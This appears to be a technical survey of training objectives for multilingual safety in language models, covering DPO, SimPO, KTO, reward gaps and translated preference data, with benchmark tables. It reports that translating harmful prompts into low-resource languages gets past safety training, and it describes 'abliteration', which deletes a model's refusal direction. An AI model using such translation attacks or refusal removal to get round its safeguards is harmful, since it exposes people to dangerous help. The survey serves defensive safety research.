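# Training objectives for multilingual safety: cross-lingual preference optimisation and language-balanced losses

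## The safety gap between languages and the training losses involved

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Most of the examples in this safety training are in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it fully when it is translated into Swahili, Bengali or another low-resource language, meaning one with little text and little annotated data available for training. Researchers try to close this gap with multilingual safety training. One approach is to change the training objective, or loss, which is a formula that scores the model's outputs. Training adjusts the model to lower that score.

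*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to put 100 English questions on safety-related subjects into five other languages, then posed every version to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The questions got past the model's safety training 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time in Swahili. The paper counts any response other than a meaningful refusal as getting past the training, so some of the Swahili answers may have merely missed the point, but the difference is still very large.

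The obvious way to close the safety gap is to train on more safety data in more languages. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that machine translation into low-resource languages is often noisy and that the usual training methods work poorly on noisy data. This has led to interest in losses that make better use of the English safety training a model already has.

### The size of the gap in 2026

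A newer measurement, in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026), covers far more languages. MSafeTemp, the dataset released with the paper, contains harmful and harmless prompts for training and testing in up to 60 languages. Harmful prompts are hard to translate in bulk because a well-trained model tends to refuse to translate them. The team therefore replaced the words that make each English prompt harmful with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance". A model translated the remaining innocuous sentence, then filled the slot directly in the target language. Each prompt has a main version and two paraphrases per language, with up to five fillings for each.

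The test prompts are based on two English sets. HarmBench supplies 200 direct requests for harmful help, and WildGuardMix supplies 500 requests that are more elaborate and try to persuade the model to comply. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew unsafe help from each of eight open models. The English columns use the original prompts, and the translated columns give averages over the MSafeTemp versions.

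| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
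| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The gap depends on the model. Olmo has a perfect score on HarmBench in English but fails on roughly one in seven translated prompts. Qwen has almost no gap. Llama does worse in English than in other languages on both sets. This may be partly because models give muddled answers in languages they handle poorly, and the judge in this study counts only unsafe help as a failure. Testing in English alone would have ranked Olmo among the safest models and Llama last, but Olmo comes last on the translated HarmBench prompts.

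The English HarmBench column rests on 200 prompts, so Qwen's 0.5% is a single failure and its apparent improvement after translation is not meaningful. Olmo's increase is much too large to be explained by chance in a sample of that size. A more serious concern is that the translated prompts also differ from the English ones in their fillings and phrasing. On WildGuardMix, the paraphrases made the models fail more often than the main versions did, by up to 3.7 percentage points, so phrasing explains some of the apparent language gap there. The paraphrases had no such effect on HarmBench. An average over 60 languages can also hide very poor results in a few of them, and it reflects only one attempt per prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues found that many prompts worked with some fillings and failed with others, so an attacker who keeps trying will succeed more often than the table suggests.

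Earlier studies found a wider gap. According to a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that an attacker could get past GPT-4 on 79% of harmful English prompts by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues reported in 2024 that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

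There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless for the bare model, and 99.53% on claude.ai, where the model also receives safety instructions. Each figure pools prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which could hide differences between them. With equal numbers of prompts, six languages at 96% and a seventh at about 87% would also give 94.67%. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, results differed only minimally between those seven languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also generated a harder set of 140,000 prompts, harmful and harmless, but ran it only in English. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with prompts in multiple languages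 in 2025. For Claude, the gap between widely spoken languages looks small, but these figures can't be used to estimate the gap for Swahili or Hausa.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reward models

Nearly all the other objectives in this subject modify a few standard losses, so it helps to understand those first.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

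Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $D$ is the set of training examples, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the answer, $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. Lowering the loss therefore makes the given answer more likely, and in safety training that answer is usually a refusal.

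To make SFT multilingual, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated the English examples into each target language (one in which the training is meant to improve the model's safety) and summed the loss over the combined set. Nothing in the formula refers to language, so a Swahili example is one more term in the sum. SFT also shows the model only good answers.

Preference training does show bad answers. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ (here, the safe one) and a worse answer $y_l$ (the unsafe one). In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model $R_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Its loss is

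$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair of answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If both answers score the same, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. If the safe answer scores 2 points higher, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

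Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big(R_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training prompts and over the answers the model writes to them, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy. Without it, the model could wander off into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

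### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can skip both steps, with a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their starting point is that the best possible solution to the reinforcement-learning problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

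In words, the best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with a high reward $r$. The factor $Z(x)$ just rescales the result so that the probabilities of all answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Now solve for the reward, and put the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

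This is DPO's implicit reward. Apart from the $Z(x)$ term, it measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Put it into the reward-model loss above, and the $Z(x)$ terms of the two answers cancel. The difference in square brackets is the log-ratio, since subtracting logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio. With $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ as its symbol, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

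The $Z$ terms are guaranteed to cancel only when both answers respond to the same prompt. If one answer responds to an English prompt and the other to its Swahili translation, the two $Z$ terms may not be equal.

In an invented example of what the loss does, a harmful prompt in Swahili has a 20-token refusal and a 40-token unsafe answer, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after some training |
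|---|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 20 | −40 | −36 |
| Unsafe answer | 40 | −48 | −52 |

Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. After some training, the refusal's log-ratio has risen to 4 and the unsafe answer's has fallen to $-4$. The expression inside the sigmoid is now $0.1 \times (4 - (-4)) = 0.8$, and since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the loss has fallen to 0.37. The pair's gradient weight is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31, so pairs on which the model has made less progress now have more influence on training.

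The DPO loss starts at 0.69 even for an English prompt that the model already refuses every time. DPO's implicit reward measures change since the start of training, so it is zero at the start in every language. It therefore does not measure how much better the model already was at refusing harmful prompts in English than in Swahili.

### SimPO and the reward gap

A variant called SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token:

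$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The training loss has the same shape as before, with $\beta$ now simply a scaling factor and an added margin $\gamma$ by which the better answer should win:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

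Dividing log-probability by length matters a good deal for safety because refusals tend to be short, unsafe answers tend to be detailed, and every extra token lowers the total. In the example above, the refusal has the higher total before training (−40 against −48), but the unsafe answer is considerably more likely per token (−1.2 against −2.0). Training nearly halves the DPO loss, yet the unsafe answer is still more likely per token (−1.3 against −1.8).

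The difference between the two per-token figures is the reward gap. For a language $t$,

$$RG^{t} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w^{t} \mid x^{t})}{|y_w^{t}|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l^{t} \mid x^{t})}{|y_l^{t}|}$$

where the superscript marks the language of the prompt and of both answers. In the example it rises from −0.8 to −0.5. Zhao and colleagues computed the average gap for Llama 3.1 8B on their 100 translated questions and set it beside the share of questions that got past the model's safety training:

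| Language | Reward gap | Questions that got past (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 |

A gap of 1.58 means that the safe answer is almost five times as likely per token as the unsafe one, because $e^{1.58}$ is about 4.9. A gap of 0.05 means that it is 5% more likely. The pattern is about as regular as one could hope for from 100 questions, and the paper reports a similar one in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

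Still, the reward gap is only a rough measure of safety. It is not comparable between models. Qwen2.5 in Korean and Gemma 2 in Chinese both have a gap of 0.69, but Qwen2.5 failed on 21% of the questions and Gemma 2 on 9%. A positive gap does not mean a model is safe either, since Llama's gap in Swahili is positive and it fails more than half the time. This can happen because the gap compares two fixed, machine-translated answers, while a model writing freely can produce countless others. Within one model, a higher gap in a language is decent evidence of safer behaviour in that language, but it does not replace reading what the model writes.

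### Attack success rate and the test sets

Researchers usually measure the safety of a model's answers by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts counted as not safely handled, so lower is better. They give the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a second language model judges each answer. Studies differ over what counts as a success, particularly over invalid answers, such as unrelated or unintelligible text, which Zhao and colleagues include and Neuwinger and colleagues leave out. The 57% for Llama in Swahili and the 13.7% for Olmo therefore can't be compared directly.

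Four data sets come up repeatedly in this field:

- MultiJail has 315 English safety prompts, which Deng and colleagues had translated by hand into nine other languages.
- PKU-SafeRLHF is a large set of English preference pairs on safety questions. Researchers translate samples of it for training, and the 100 questions behind the table above come from it.
- XSafety has 28,000 items on 14 safety issues in 10 languages.
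- AdvBench-X is a multilingual version of AdvBench, an English list of harmful instructions; Zhao and colleagues report results on it in seven languages.

### What an objective can change

Most multilingual safety objectives fit, at least loosely, into a single formula:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} w_t\, L_t(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{t \neq a} d\big(q_t(\theta),\, q_a\big)$$

The first sum runs over the languages. $L_t$ is an ordinary loss, such as SFT or DPO, on the examples in language $t$, and the language weight $w_t$ is those examples' share of the total loss. The second sum compares each target language with the anchor language $a$, usually English, whose safety behaviour the method copies. The penalty $d$ grows with the difference between the values of some quantity $q$ in the two languages. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the strength of that penalty, and many methods set either $\lambda$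 or the whole first sum to zero.

A training objective can change how much each language contributes to the loss. If a developer merges 900 English examples with 100 Swahili ones and averages the loss over all of them, English gets a weight of 0.9 and Swahili 0.1, whether or not the model still needs more training in English. The developer can instead choose other weights and adjust them during training as the model's performance in some languages catches up.

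A training objective can also change the signal that the model is trained towards. Translated refusals and translated preference pairs are two options, but both pass on any translation errors. The model's own behaviour in English can be used instead. This avoids translation errors, but the signal is only as good as the model's English safety training. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English than in translation, so its English behaviour would be an odd target.

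The quantity $q$ that must agree across languages might be the reward gap, the probabilities the model gives to its next tokens, or its internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes on its way to an answer. Comparing any of these normally requires parallel prompts, meaning the same request written in several languages. Agreement alone does not guarantee safety, because a model that answers every harmful request in every language can still have a penalty of zero.

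## Training with the ordinary losses on one language or on many

The simplest approach is to keep the ordinary losses and change only the training data. A developer can train in English and hope that the effect carries over to other languages, or train on examples pooled from many languages.

### English only against twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared these options using DPO. Their data set, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages, half of which they class as low-resource. They had language models write the harmful questions directly in each language instead of translating them from English. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the safe answers, which are all refusals, and a copy of the model that no longer refuses wrote the unsafe ones. Each language has 2,889 pairs for training and 1,400 questions for testing.

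The team started from copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the refusals removed, to see what DPO does on its own. Other developers had made these copies by "abliteration", which compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, treats the average difference as a refusal direction, and deletes that direction from the model. The copies gave harmful answers to 59% (8B) and 68% (70B) of the test questions. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, after DPO on three of the team's four data mixes.

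| Language | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 | 8B, all but English | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 | 70B, all but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| German | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Spanish | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Portuguese | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
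| Polish | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Czech | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Slovak | 3.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Slovenian | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Lithuanian | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Latvian | 6.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Training on more languages clearly helped the 70B model. After training on English pairs alone, it gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of the Slovenian questions, while the balanced mix brought the rate to 1.5% or below in every language. More languages had the opposite effect on the 8B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data gave the lowest ASR at both sizes, but in their figures it gave the 8B model the highest average of the four mixes. The fourth mix, with six high-resource languages, averaged 3.2% for the 8B model and 2.9% for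 the 70B. On RTP-LX, a separate toxicity test, the 8B model also did worse after balanced training (2.2%) than after English-only training (1.0%).

The balanced run also used twelve times as many pairs as the English-only run, and both runs made three passes over their data. Some of the 70B model's improvement may therefore come from more training rather than more languages.

The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time with the same number of pairs, which allows a fairer comparison. English was the best single language, with an average ASR of 2.5% across all twelve test languages. French came next at 3.5%, and Lithuanian (15.1%) and Latvian (20.8%) came last. For seven of the other eleven languages, training on English gave a lower ASR than training on the test language itself. In Latvian, for example, the ASR was 6.2% after training on English, compared with 8.1% after training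 on Latvian.

Part of what looks like very good transfer from English comes from the model answering in the wrong language. Before DPO, 74% of the 8B model's answers to Slovak questions were in Slovak, but only 23% were after English-only training. Balanced training caused similar drops elsewhere, such as from 98% to 22% in French. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, so the problem can't be seen from ASR alone. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question.

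General knowledge barely changed. The average score on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, fell by at most about 0.3 points. However, the exam doesn't test writing, so it would not show whether a model had stopped writing in Slovak.

There are two reasons to expect worse transfer with other models and languages. First, Meta had already given both models safety training before other developers removed the refusals, and a few thousand English pairs may be enough to restore a behaviour that they could not have taught from scratch. Second, the languages are all European, and the models know even Latvian far better than Hausa or Igbo. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested a wider range of languages. After training with a version of the paper's method that used only high-resource languages, Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 23% on MultiJail.

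### The low-resource failure of 2024

An older experiment by Shen and colleagues covered languages much further from English, with poor results. They took Llama 2 7B before any safety training and translated an English preference set, HH-RLHF, into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. They pooled the data from all the languages for SFT, trained a multilingual reward model on the translated pairs, and then ran reinforcement learning on the SFT model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant ones.

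| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After multilingual SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

SFT helped about twice as much in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of the gain, probably because of the reward model. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

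Shen and colleagues traced the problem to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly English text. Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap appeared during safety training. But the safety data was balanced across languages, and SFT on a single low-resource language did not help either. That left the model's weak grasp of low-resource languages as the suspected cause.

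They tested this by repeating the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful share fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points, which is weak support for the theory. Bad translations could also explain why the model learned so little from the low-resource data, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The figures are also shaky, since only 28% of the SFT model's low-resource answers were relevant to the question.

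Newer models still have this problem. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen-3-8B had an attack success rate of about 95% in Swahili before training and after both SFT and DPO. Larger and cleaner data sets may help. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their data set, which spans 44 languages, improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal.

### Transfer of reward models and reinforcement learning

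Reward models have improved a good deal since Shen and colleagues found accuracy close to chance. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer model, built on Qwen3-8B, beats the earlier baselines on M-RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers in more than twenty languages.

Reward models' scores may still not mean the same thing in every language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared how reward models and other AI judges score the same answers in 23 languages and, as its title indicates, found higher scores in lower-resource languages. If every Swahili answer gets the same bonus, comparisons between two Swahili answers are unaffected, because the reward-model loss uses only the difference between their scores. The bonus would matter a great deal in a comparison between a Swahili answer and an English one.

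Earlier results were mixed, and differed mostly between high-resource and low-resource languages. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian ones. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that, on summarisation and open-ended dialogue, a reward model from one language could guide training in another, and sometimes did so better than a reward model from the target language itself. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) uses this transfer to build preference pairs. The model writes four answers to each translated prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. This avoids translating answers, but the quality of the pairs depends on how well the reward model judges answers in that language.

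Reinforcement learning also transfers between languages, at least on reasoning problems. The largest study is *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The researchers trained nine models in 11 languages, one language at a time and then all together, on puzzles that a program can check. The table shows the average gain in accuracy on those puzzles, in percentage points.

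| Trained in | Tested in English | Tested in French | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 23.2 | 20.7 |

Training on Spanish improved French almost as much as training on French did (25.6 points). Swahili improved far more from training on its own data than from any other run, including the pooled run, where it was only one of eleven languages. Some combinations of model and training language also caused large drops in performance on other tasks and languages.

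An earlier comparison, *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), found that reinforcement learning generalised across languages much better than SFT, by 12 to 35 points for one small model, and that training in German beat training in English. These results are promising for safety training, but a puzzle has the same right answer in every language, and a program can verify it. Safety training needs a reward model or an AI judge to check the responses, and that checker has to understand the language they are written in, such as Swahili.

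### Why DPO does not see the existing gap

DPO has a weakness of its own that would remain even with perfect data, and it follows from the formula. For a single preference pair, write the model's margin as

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. A negative margin means that the unsafe answer is the more likely one. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, and its gradient is

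$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\; \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\; \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

The middle factor is the gradient weight, which is supposed to concentrate training on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

Since the model starts out identical to the reference model, every pair in every language begins with a weight of $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. These initial weights don't reflect how unsafe the model already is in Swahili, because the loss subtracts $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, which contains that information.

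SimPO has no reference model, so the reward gap does affect how heavily it weights each pair. Llama 3.1's average reward gaps from the previous section are 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. With $\beta = 2$ and, for simplicity, $\gamma = 0$, the English weight is $\sigma(-3.16)$, about 0.04, and the Swahili weight is $\sigma(-0.1)$, about 0.48. SimPO would therefore weight a typical Swahili pair about twelve times as heavily as a typical English one.

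Equal weights don't guarantee equal updates in DPO, because the weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$, which also varies between pairs. For instance, if the model already gives every token of a refusal a probability close to 1, those probabilities can't rise much further. But the weight is the only factor meant to direct training towards mistakes, and at the start it is the same for safe and unsafe languages. In a pooled data set, each language's share of the total weight is then equal to its share of the pairs, unless the developer sets explicit language weights.

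The weights begin to differ as training goes on, but they reflect how much the model has improved since the start rather than how safe it is now. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the result "premature satisfaction". The last column below applies the numbers from their example, with $\beta = 1$, to a hypothetical Swahili pair. The English column is added for comparison.

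| | English pair | Swahili pair |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before training | 3 | −3 |
| Margin after some training | 5 | −1 |
| More likely answer now | Safe | Unsafe |
| DPO weight now | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| HyPO weight now | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Both margins have risen by 2, so the two pairs have the same DPO loss. Further training now does little to raise either margin, although the model still ranks the Swahili answers in the wrong order. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that the loss can keep falling while the model still prefers the worse answer.

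As a fix, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so that a reference model that prefers the wrong answer is treated as neutral. On general instruction-following tests, HyPO improved on DPO by a relative 41% on average. They did not design it for multilingual safety, but it is meant for cases such as a language in which the model starts out unsafe.

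### How translation errors corrupt preference pairs

Most multilingual preference data is machine-translated, and a translation error can spoil a preference pair in several ways. If the prompt loses its harmful meaning, training on the pair teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. If the refusal is garbled, the model learns to write garbled refusals. If the unsafe answer becomes harmless, the two answers no longer differ in safety, and the model can learn little from the pair.

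Machine translation often seems to soften harmful language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Translate did this when translating 10,000 English preference pairs into Hausa. Human editors corrected the Hausa in 3,000 of the pairs to restore the harmful meaning. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the corrected pairs alone or all 10,000.

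The 7,000 uncorrected pairs helped SFT, cutting refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 24.5% and making refusals of harmful prompts more fluent. They had almost no effect on DPO, where refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 11%. The proposed explanation is that SFT uses only the safe answer, which is useful even when imperfect, while DPO needs a contrast between the two answers, and in many uncorrected pairs both answers are safe.

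This is plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of it. The untrained model already "refused" every harmful prompt, mostly because its Hausa was too weak to produce a harmful answer, so no method could raise the refusal rate. The DPO models also scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure, and their Hausa was also very poor. DPO may have undone the earlier SFT, regardless of the quality of the preference pairs.

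An error that swaps the better and worse answers is rarer, but DPO handles it badly. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a language's pairs are swapped and that the pairs are otherwise alike, so that raising the scaled margin $m = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$ on the correct pairs lowers it equally on the swapped ones. As training succeeds, the correct pairs' weight, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks and the swapped pairs' weight, $\sigma(m)$, grows. The two forces balance when

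$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of pairs swapped, progress stops at $m = 2.2$, and with 30% it stops at 0.85. The Swahili pair in the table above started at −3, so the model would still prefer the unsafe answer even at the lower error rate. Real pairs vary and training rarely runs to this balance point, but the example shows how noise and DPO's blind spot add up in the languages where both are greatest.

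*MuRating* (2025), which trains a model to rate the quality of multilingual text, argues that a comparison between two texts survives translation better than an absolute score does, because the pair remains valid as long as the better text is still better. This is reasonable for general quality, but it applies less well to safety data, where translation tends to weaken the harmful content that the comparison depends on.

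Better translation and filtering help. Zhao and colleagues translated the same preference data with three sizes of one translation model. The ordinary losses gave quite different results with each size and performed poorly even with the best. The earlier review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes work on Hindi by Paul and colleagues, who translated with a large language model and filtered its output. Their 40,000 filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones.

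Writing the pairs directly in each language avoids translation, but the pairs can still be noisy. In RefusEU, a manual check of 100 pairs per language found that every safe answer was a proper refusal, but only 57 of the German "unsafe" answers were dangerous, compared with 93 of the English ones. Yet French and German, whose "unsafe" answers were among the least dangerous, were the best languages to train on after English. Weak contrast between safe and unsafe answers therefore can't have been the main reason that training on the other languages worked less well.

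### Training without pairs

In some languages, good pairs are too scarce to begin with. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, faced this with Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled good or bad. Its reward is the same log-ratio that DPO uses, without the scaling factor, $r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss for an answer falls as the following value rises:

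$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good and bad answers. KTO can therefore train on harmless prompts that have one good answer and no bad one. But as with DPO, the loss at the start of training doesn't reflect how unsafe the model is in any language, because $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero.

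The team trained SEA-Lion, a Llama 3 8B model adapted for Southeast Asia, on Singaporean forum texts, half of them harmful. They measured the following percentages on separate test prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
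| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |
| SFT, then KTO-S | 8.5 | 99.5 | 4.1 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. Adding KTO gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, largely because its training data included harmless prompts. Without them, KTO led to even more refusals of harmless requests than SFT followed by DPO. DPO could also use harmless prompts if each helpful answer were paired with a needless refusal, but the study did not try this.

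Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate. If the model refused 99.6% of harmful prompts and 8.7% of its answers were classified as toxic, then nearly all the toxic answers were also refusals. Either one of the two classifiers is often wrong, or the refusals must repeat offensive words.

KTO-S, a modified version of KTO, is designed to reduce sudden jumps in drift during training. In ordinary KTO, a good answer with $r = 10$ gets a gradient about 38 times as large when $z_0$ is 10 as when it is 5 (with $\beta = 1$), so the model changes faster when it has already drifted further. KTO-S replaces $z_0$ with $-z_0$ whenever $r$ is positive, so more drift reduces the gradient for that answer. This made training steadier but did not make the final model clearly safer, and after SFT it raised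 refusals of harmless prompts from 1.0% to 4.1%.

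## Weighting languages in the loss

Equal amounts of data in every language worked well for the 70B model in the RefusEU experiments, but most developers have far more safety data in English than in Swahili. They can make up for some of the difference through the language weights $w_t$ in the first sum of the general formula:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t w_t\, L_t(\theta), \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

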